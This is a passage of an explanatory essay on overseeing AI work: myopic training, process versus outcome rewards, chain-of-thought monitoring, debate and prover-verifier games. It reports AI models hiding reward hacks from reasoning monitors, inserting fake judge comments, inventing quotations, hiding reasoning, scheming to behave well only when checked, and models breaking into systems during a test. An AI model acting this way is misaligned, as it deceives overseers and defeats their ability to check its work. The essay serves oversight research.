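A system trained on approval could learn move 37 if it had a better overseer, such as KataGo, which rates the move highly. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to delegate evaluation to a predictor, but they warn that the overseer then has to trust it. In the loan experiment, for example, expert forecasters might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the step without knowing why it scored well. This hardly matters in Go, because winning is exactly what the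 players want. Human professionals would probably approve the move today too, but they learned its value from machines trained on results.

MONA is also the wrong method for Go, since the score can't be faked and a lost game does no harm. Its drawbacks are worth accepting when a false result would do serious harm and nobody could tell it from a real one. Someone judging a finished plan can apply the same rule by rejecting any step whose purpose no trusted judge can see in advance. That would have ruled out the photograph in front of the lens, but also a few brilliant plans.

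Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that overseers should see a simulation of the consequences rather than ignore them, so that a model can't win approval with flattering advice that turns out badly. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this may help with flattery, which takes one step, but brings back hacks that take several steps. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a different objection in 2020, that a model may pick up goals of its own during training and pursue them over many steps, even if no reward encouraged it to look ahead. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim only that MONA removes one incentive to cheat.

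They also describe a compromise in which the system learns from the real results of the next few steps and from the overseer's approval for everything after that. In the camera experiment, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made hacking more common. Nobody can say in advance how many steps are safe for a real system.

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring for now rather than use MONA, because AI systems were still weak and were used mostly where little could go wrong. That advice is worth reconsidering after a summer in which AI models broke into Hugging Face and attacked strangers during a British government test.

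## What reading the system's reasoning adds, and when it misleads

To approve a step before its results are in, someone has to read and judge it. Reading the steps can also help after the work is finished, because a good result doesn't show whether the method was sound. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called a chain of thought, is often the easiest evidence to get of how they reached an answer.

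The system's reasoning is worth reading when no complete check covers the claim that matters, which is usually the case for claims about the method or the system's conduct. But the reasoning can contain wrong steps even when the answer is right, and it may not describe how the system actually produced the answer.

### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train a system. They can supervise outcomes, rewarding final results however the system reached them, or supervise process, dividing a task into steps that people can understand and judging those steps directly.

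In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued for judging systems by their process. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. They argue that many important tasks are like this. Nobody can wait 30 years to learn whether a vaccine forecast was right, but people can judge today whether the forecaster used good studies. They add that a system can't game a measure of its results if nobody scores it on them.

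They also saw the main obstacle, which is that a developer can almost always get a higher score on any one measure by training the whole system on it. In image recognition and language, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Supervising process also requires people who know what a good step looks like, and for a superhuman strategy there may be no such people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the layout of computer chips as an example. Measuring a chip's size and power use is enough to reward good layouts, but judging the design steps takes detailed expert knowledge.

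Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on grade-school maths problems. One model learned from those of its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then read 200 solutions with right answers from each model and found at least one mistaken step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's.

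The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough. The first model's figure is 7.9% if we count only mistakes that both raters marked, and 31.7% if we count mistakes that either rater marked. The second model did better, with 4.8% and 18.0%.

The researchers also trained models to score solutions. Some learned from human marks on each step, and others learned only from whether the final answer was right. The scores from the second group agreed with the human marks 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train them only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that it was easier for the model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. When a scorer trained only on final answers picked the best of 96 solutions from the model that imitated people, the share of right answers with a mistaken step fell from 11.4% to 4.4%.

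Rewarding correct answers can teach a system to favour good steps, at least in school maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other work. For example, a system scored on user satisfaction may score higher by manipulating its users.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI revisited the question with harder problems from maths competitions and 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A scorer trained on these judgements chose a right answer for about 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes the step-trained scorer as much more reliable, but says it is unknown how far the result extends beyond maths.

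Training has since relied heavily on outcomes wherever a program can check them. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by rewarding right answers in maths and programs that passed tests. Its researchers had also tried scoring steps, but reported that steps were hard to define and judge, and that using a trained judge encouraged reward hacking. The older idea of judging steps is still used when steps are approved in advance, as *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes.

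### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Suppose a student is asked for the largest possible product of two nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The student tries ½ and ½, gets ¼, and gives that as the answer. The answer is right, but trying one pair doesn't show that no other pair has a larger product. The same method would give ½ for the largest sum of their squares, but the correct answer is 1, from the numbers 1 and 0.

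In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Sheng, Lyu and colleagues found that language models often make this kind of mistake. They gave 29 models olympiad-level inequality problems. AI judges checked the final answer and then looked for four common faults in the steps, including drawing a general conclusion from special cases. OpenAI's o1 gave a right answer with acceptable steps less than 10% of the time. Models scored up to 65.5 percentage points lower when the steps were judged as well as the answer.

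The stricter score may be too harsh, because a missing step isn't necessarily wrong, and an expert could sometimes supply it. The models are also old. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. So a large gap between answers and reasoning isn't inevitable, but a high score on answers doesn't show that the gap has closed.

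Someone who checks only answers may not notice invalid reasoning until the questions change. Suppose 100 answers are all correct, but 20 of them come from a shortcut. On 100 new questions where the shortcut fails, the score would drop to about 80.

A tester can look for this problem without reading any reasoning, by choosing questions on which a tempting bad method gives the wrong answer. Asking the student for the sum of squares would have revealed the bad method. But to find such questions, the tester needs some idea of what the bad method might be, and reading the reasoning is a good way to get one.

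Some wrong steps in a model's reasoning are only errors of wording. In one problem Uesato and colleagues used, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get 12. The same calculation would work for other numbers, so the nonsensical sentence is weak evidence about whether the model would fail next time.

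### When the text leaves out the real reason

People do long multiplication on paper because they can't hold all the digits in their heads, so anyone who looks at the page can see most of the work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. Models can't complete some tasks without writing out their reasoning, so if the most dangerous behaviour needs long reasoning in ordinary language, a reader has a chance to notice it. The paper also accepts that the written reasoning is incomplete, because much of a model's calculation happens in its internal numbers and doesn't have to appear in words.

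A system's written reasoning can be very useful even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a monitor that sees only a model's actions and outputs does far worse than one that also reads its reasoning. Longer reasoning also tended to reveal more. But these results come from models whose developers had mostly left the reasoning alone, and training can change what a model writes.

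Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

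If the 26% increase means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would then have kept hacking about as openly as before in most cases, though in far fewer words, and added many hacks that it didn't mention.

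The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A user can create the same pressure on a smaller scale by asking for ten solutions and keeping the one with the most innocent-looking reasoning, which also selects for reasoning that doesn't mention problems. When the reasoning looks suspicious, it is safer to reject the solution and find out what went wrong than to keep trying until the reasoning looks clean.

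### Models that need to write less

The case for reading the reasoning also gets weaker if models can do more without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, models could do tasks that take humans about three minutes. That length was growing exponentially and could reach 25 minutes by 2030 if the trend continues.

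Three minutes of thought is probably too short to work out a complicated plan for gaining power, but Redwood Research thinks it may be long enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. Deciding to copy an answer takes similarly little thought. Reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is therefore better evidence against a complicated scheme than against a quick decision to cheat. A log of actions can partly make up for this, since a model that copies an answer still has to open the file containing it.

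The three-minute figure is also a minimum, because the researchers measured models that wrote no reasoning, and they point out that a model might learn to hide its reasoning in text that looks harmless.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, the task it learns in its first stage of training. This is a problem for anyone who depends on written reasoning, because developers deliberately lower perplexity to make models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading labs to publish the relationship for their own models.

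Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model, which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes a word. In documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

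A model might also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tests this with harmless instructions, such as asking a model to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. In March 2026 it found that models struggled to comply. Wang and colleagues have since found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Cheng also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a crime, and Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect. They still conclude that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as models become more intelligent.

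The UK government's AISI has reached a similar view from its own work. It reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. AISI also says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so giving up on it would be premature.

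Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning contains more information about its final output. This training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example after training against a monitor. It seems promising, but reasoning can predict an output without giving the real reason for it. "I'll change line 40 because it contains the bug" predicts the change even if the model copied the fix from the internet.

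### Judging the work and judging its author

Written reasoning is only one part of how a result came about. In a 2025 essay on using AI for safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a research paper, and evaluating the process that produced it, which includes the AI system itself, how its developers made it, and anything else that led to the output. A reader who checks a paper's calculations is evaluating the output, while one who trusts the paper because its author has been careful for 20 years is evaluating the process. Someone who thinks move 37 was probably good because a strong player chose it is also evaluating the process.

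Carlsmith thinks most real evaluations combine checking outputs with examining the process that produced them, and he expects the same for AI. Developers can study how a system behaves on tasks where they can check its outputs thoroughly, then use experiments and any evidence from inside the model to work out whether it will behave the same way on tasks that are harder to check. Suppose a company wants an AI's advice on which drugs to develop. It could first ask about past projects whose results the AI has never seen, and read the AI's reasoning to see whether it weighs the evidence sensibly. If it does, the company has some reason to trust its advice on new drugs.

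This combination works only if good behaviour on the checked tasks carries over to the unchecked ones. A scheming AI, which deliberately deceives people in pursuit of power, might behave well wherever it expects a check. Carlsmith thinks behavioural experiments can be extremely powerful if developers can rule out scheming, even when they can't see much of what happens inside the model. If they can't rule it out, he thinks safe use probably requires strong ways of checking the outputs themselves.

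He is most optimistic about work that people can test by experiment or check with formal methods, and less optimistic about work they can judge only by thinking about it, such as philosophy. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use reasoning as a substitute for results, because people most want to rely on a system's reasoning when they can't test its conclusions, which is also when they have the least evidence of whether the reasoning is good.

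### How much clean reasoning should count

A model is unlikely to describe a hack it didn't attempt, so suspicious reasoning is usually a strong reason to reject a solution. Clean reasoning is only a weak reason to accept one, because a model can easily attempt a hack without mentioning it.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence change as a model's reasoning reveals fewer of its hacks. Suppose 10% of the solutions that pass a test are hacks, and 1% of honest solutions come with reasoning that looks suspicious. The first two rows of the table use the shares of silent hacks from the start and end of Google's training run.

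| Hacks the model doesn't mention | Chance of a hack if the reasoning looks suspicious | Chance of a hack if the reasoning looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 91% | 1% |
| 36.4% | 88% | 4% |
| 90% | 53% | 9% |

In the first row, clean reasoning is good evidence because it lowers the chance of a hack from 10% to about 1%. In the last row, it is almost no evidence. But a user rarely knows which row applies. Google could estimate the share of silent hacks only because the solutions contained other signs of hacking. Suspicious reasoning should worry the user in every row, even though nearly half of the solutions with such reasoning in the last row are not hacks.

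Those false alarms are a reason to read suspicious passages carefully before rejecting anything. A model may consider a shortcut and decide against it, or write a clumsy sentence like the one about two days in a day. If it matters how the model reached its answer, the user can change a fact and see whether the answer changes, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality in the loan applications.

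A bad argument weakens only the claims that depend on it, so mistakes in a model's notes don't invalidate a theorem that Lean has confirmed. But if the model wrote in its notes that it used somebody else's password, the user has good reason to reject the claim that it behaved acceptably, and to find out what else it did with the password.

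## Use a second AI to check what people cannot follow

A system's reasoning can be too long or too difficult for a person to check by reading it. A second AI may still be able to find a mistake and show it to someone who would not have spotted it alone.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the calculation to defend its code. The reviewer objects to a step that relies on a software library, and the first AI cites the library's manual. The reviewer answers that the manual covers a different version from the one the company runs. A person can quickly look up which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

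### One path through a trillion endings

Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, and the player to move always has two choices. It can then end in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. One AI, the proposer, says the starting position is worth 5 points to White if both sides play perfectly. A second AI, the challenger, disagrees. A judge knows the rules and can count the points in a finished game, but plays badly.

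The proposer first has to say what each of the two next positions is worth. A position is worth the larger of the two values on White's turn and the smaller on Black's. If the proposer answers 5 and 2 with White to move, the judge can see that these values fit the original claim of 5. But if that claim is wrong, at least one of the two new values must be wrong too. The challenger names a wrong one, and the proposer has to defend it in the same way.

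Each step halves the number of endings in dispute. About a billion are left after 10 steps, a million after 20, and one after 40. The judge counts the points in that one finished game.

If the count contradicts the proposer's last number, the judge knows for certain that the proposer said something false. The original 5 could still be right, because the mistake may concern a move that doesn't affect the result. If the count agrees, the judge knows only what one finished game is worth. How strongly this supports the claim that the starting position is worth 5 depends on the challenger. A challenger that could recognise every false number would have led the judge to a wrong ending if there was one, while one that picked branches at random would have had about a one in a trillion chance of reaching the only wrong ending.

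The judge never learns why the position is worth 5 or sees the other trillion endings. The judge also could not predict from this debate when the proposer's strategy would fail, so the procedure replaces understanding with trust in the challenger's ability.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer a question, take turns making short statements, and try to win a human judge's approval. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

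In one example of a debate, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the point that matters most, so the judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places.

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about an idealised version of debate. A judge who sees only one AI's answer and supporting evidence can settle questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. The judge asks whether some x passes the check. With an opponent, the judge asks whether some x passes whatever y the opponent replies, and each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of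 questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is the question of who wins a game of limited length with perfect play.

The result assumes that both debaters always find their best argument, however much computing that takes, and that the judge makes no mistake in the final decision. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

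Go shows how much the first assumption matters. Irving and colleagues suggest judging a move by having two copies of a strong program play on from it until a novice can count the score. One game would settle whether the move was good if both players were perfect, but real players make mistakes, so we can learn little about move 37 from AlphaGo's win in game 2. Two copies of a program may also share a weakness, such as KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones.

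*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) relaxes the second assumption by allowing a human judge to make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries it out incorrectly. Somebody has to measure both rates for each use.

In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge, a third program, couldn't see the picture, only the pixels that the debaters took turns revealing, six in total. It chose the right answer in 88.9% of debates, compared with 59.4% when it was given six random pixels. But when the lying debater didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of debates. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, and few arguments rest on facts that are so easy to check.

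### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem they found when they tested debate with people in every role. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake in it.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks some number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. A debater who could tell every time could also factor the number, which nobody knows how to do.

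In the game with a trillion endings, this honest debater would be a challenger who knows the 5 is wrong but has to guess at every branch. The judge would almost certainly reach a true ending and side with the proposer.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why its argument is easier to check. They were more worried by physics questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater supports the answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way. After several rounds the argument very likely contains something false, but the debater doesn't know where and so can't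 reveal it.

A judge can't reject an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are often long too. One honest physics argument had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. Even if each of 30 steps has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

The PSPACE result doesn't help here because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with real debaters, people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or strong enough to still hold if it has a few. They expected many important decisions to have no such argument, because experts often know things from long experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson could check.

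### Asking the challenger for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by changing the challenger's task. The proposer still breaks its argument into smaller claims, but the challenger, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The proposer then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. The proposer's reward is larger the further off the estimate was, provided the proposer got the direction right.

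Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance and still rate the conclusion as certainly false. The proposer will probably pick a true claim, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the proposer gets little reward. If the proposer hides the flaw the same way one level further down, the error there is about one point, so the dishonest argument is no longer worth making.

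But an estimator could give the same ten numbers when all ten claims are true. An honest proposer could then show only that one estimate was 10 points too low, even though the estimate for the conclusion was completely wrong. The method can't distinguish these situations, so it rejects both arguments.

An honest argument can win only if it is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts leave only a small doubt about the conclusion. For example, if 60 of 90 studies support a drug, the claim that most of them support it is false only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If each of the 60 has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim is false is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. In a proof whose 60 steps must all hold, a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 60% chance that at least one is wrong.

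The method also works only if the honest proposer can determine whether each of its smaller claims is true and the person judges correctly at the end. The proven upper limit on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra claim in a step, so the guarantee is impractical for an argument that lists 60 studies in a single step. The dishonest side loses only on average, and only against an estimator that has had enough training.

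These conditions rule out many correct arguments, but this errs on the safer side, because an honest estimator can beat a dishonest proposer even when the argument is unstable. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three of its authors found and corrected the error.

### Chess players with dishonest advisers

In 2023, chess players on the forum LessWrong tried a version of this problem on themselves. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a weak player called Alex faced a computer that was too strong for him. He had three advisers who were much better at chess than he was. One was honest and two were trying to make him lose, but he didn't know which one was honest.

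Alex won, but afterwards he gave a 70% chance that one of the liars had been the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice early on to gain his trust, and the computer's position collapsed before they could exploit that trust. One liar talked Alex out of a queen move by making up a threat to trap the queen. The threat turned out to be real, so the lie saved him from a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a strong pawn advance that involved a sacrifice, and everyone found it suspicious.

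The second game had a larger gap in skill and a worse result. A beginner with three advisers rated around 1900 was running out of time when one of the dishonest advisers suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the beginner took the rook and lost. The advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with someone so inexperienced, so they had to argue from general principles, which can be cited for a bad move as easily as for a good one.

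*AI debate*, a related exercise from the same month, let readers question two pretend AIs about a chess position. One reader questioned both at length and decided with 75% confidence to trust the deceptive one, whose move turned a winning position into a losing one. The reader had set several traps to catch a liar but never asked about the capture that refuted the move.

A proper debate might have avoided this. In the exercise, the AIs could only answer the reader's questions, not reply to each other, so the reader, who was the weaker player, had to decide where to look, whereas the challenger decides in the game with a trillion endings. But even in a proper debate, the honest AI would have had to convince the reader, who admitted that the refutation was still unclear six moves in.

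These are a few games between volunteers, and none of the advisers was close to superhuman. But they show that a player can get a good result while being wrong about which adviser helped. Someone who took advice from Alex's favourite adviser in the next game might get a worse result.

### Do debates help the judge?

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, often a wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made this comparison with people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, to 60.0%.

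*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people as judges on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which only one AI argues its side, did not raise it.

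The improvement is encouraging, but guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right after the debate, and 92 people tossing coins could easily do as well. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

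In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They had one model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. The judge also checked less after seeing the critic's view, which it treated as testimony to summarise.

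Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing two things before relying on a critic: whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Letting both sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement together and gave the judge the result. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did slightly worse for two stronger ones. Working together is riskier than debate if one AI is trying to deceive, because the judge relies on the agreement the AIs reach.

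### Training against a critic

A critic may be more useful during training, when a system could otherwise learn to fool its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model for maths solutions that a weaker model accepted, and used the true answers, which neither model saw, to measure the results.

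Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time.

In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge. More important for real use, accuracy stayed at its peak, so the developers didn't need the true answers to know when to stop training.

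The critic also cheated when its critiques could be any length, winning nearly every time by writing more and more because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to keep critiques between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did because it got no reward for agreeing. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the other side reply helped in that case, but not in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

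Kenton and colleagues say that questions of value or taste may be much harder to judge than maths problems, which have definite answers. Even so, their result is the best evidence so far that a critic can keep a stronger model from exploiting a weaker judge.

### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train a system to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated both training steps several times.

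People then checked the solutions in limited time. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier, but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore made the helpful solutions clearer and the sneaky ones more convincing, so a clear solution is trustworthy only if other evidence shows which role the model is playing.

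A model trained only to get the right answer was more accurate than one also trained to be clear, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by leaving the accurate model as it is and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer.

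### Would better critics be enough?

Jan Leike, one of Kirchner's co-authors, doubts that people alone will be able to reject every bad proposal for making AI safe. He is more optimistic about people with AI help, who could find flaws they would otherwise miss. Rejecting some good proposals as well matters little, because an AI can write more.

A sceptic answered him with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page proposals, only a small fraction of those that look good to an evaluator are good, because being good is an extra, demanding condition, and helping the evaluator doesn't change that. Others objected that the same reasoning would count against nearly all human work, and that the sceptic had ignored how good the evaluator is. The sceptic replied that human authors can also examine the thinking behind their own proposals, while an AI could more easily invent a convincing account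 of how it reached one.

Even an imperfect critic can greatly reduce the risk of choosing a fake plan. In the vault example, 30 of the 50 plans with perfect footage were fakes. Suppose a critic exposes 27 of the fakes and wrongly rejects five of the 20 good plans. That leaves 15 good plans and three fakes, so a random choice is a fake 17% of the time instead of 60%.

But an AI that keeps training against this critic may learn to produce the three fakes that the critic misses. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this problem in early experiments. Critics that stayed fixed while the main model trained worked no better than no critic, so the critic had to keep training too.

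## What is lost when a correct result is accepted without understanding

Even if a strategy has passed a check that covers everything its user wants from it, understanding it would still add something. In the earlier coin game, players remove one, three or four coins at a time and try to take the last one. The table for piles of up to seven coins is complete and correct, but it doesn't help with a pile of 1,000.

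Someone who asks why the table comes out as it does can find a rule for piles of any size. Each row depends only on the rows one, three and four coins smaller. Piles of 0, 1, 2 and 3 coins are lost, won, lost and won for the player to move, and so are piles of 7, 8, 9 and 10. Because any four consecutive results determine the next one, the pattern repeats every seven coins. The player to move therefore loses if the pile is a multiple of seven or two more than one. With 1,000 coins, the only winning move is to take four, which leaves 996, or 142 × 7 + 2.

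A player who knows this can also tell when the rule stops working. If the players allow one, two or three coins instead, the old table is useless, but the same reasoning quickly gives a new rule of leaving a multiple of four. The player can teach either rule to a friend in one sentence.

Some strategies may have no such rule. The table behind a 243-move win in chess has billions of entries, and perhaps no description of it is short enough for a person to learn.

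### Why some mathematicians want more than a correct proof

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay on AI, with this line and adds an example from his own work as a mathematician. The hard part of proving one of his best theorems was finding the right definitions, and after that the proof was easy. The definitions turned out to be more useful than the theorem. He used one of them to solve a well-known problem in his field, and they later appeared in a 700-page book.

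Thurston wrote *On proof and progress in mathematics* in response to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he had offered a grand insight into geometry but never fully published the proof. He was therefore defending understanding that came without a complete proof, rather than readable proofs, whereas an unread Lean proof is complete but comes without understanding. His essay is a good argument that understanding matters, but it doesn't show that a complete proof is worth little without it.

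In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October. They grant for the sake of argument that the statement is right and the checker has no bugs, and ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. Such a proof gives people one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and a student can't learn a technique from it to use on another problem.

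Their best evidence that correctness isn't all that matters is that mathematicians prize new proofs of theorems they already accept. The prime number theorem describes roughly how common primes are among large numbers. Mathematicians had accepted it for half a century when Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof, which others valued even though the theorem was not in doubt.

They also describe the history of Leonhard Euler's 1750 formula for solids with flat faces, in which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. It works for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a hundred years before settling which solids the formula covers. A proof assistant would have saved some time by rejecting a proof that the formula holds for every solid. But mathematicians wouldn't have learned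 from the rejection that a hole through the solid lowers the number by two.

An unread proof might get in the way of understanding. DeMillo and Lipton cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that large numbers of machine solutions that nobody has absorbed discourage people from looking for more insightful ones. Bessis has seen this on a small scale. He once announced a theorem on his last slide at a conference and never wrote up the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone's reason to.

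In November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. De Toffoli and Duede use the case to ask what a proof is for in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The quotation marks in the title reflect their view on that question and are no reason to doubt the theorem. They say mathematicians have traditionally been able to understand and share proofs. Such a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because in principle they can work through the argument themselves.

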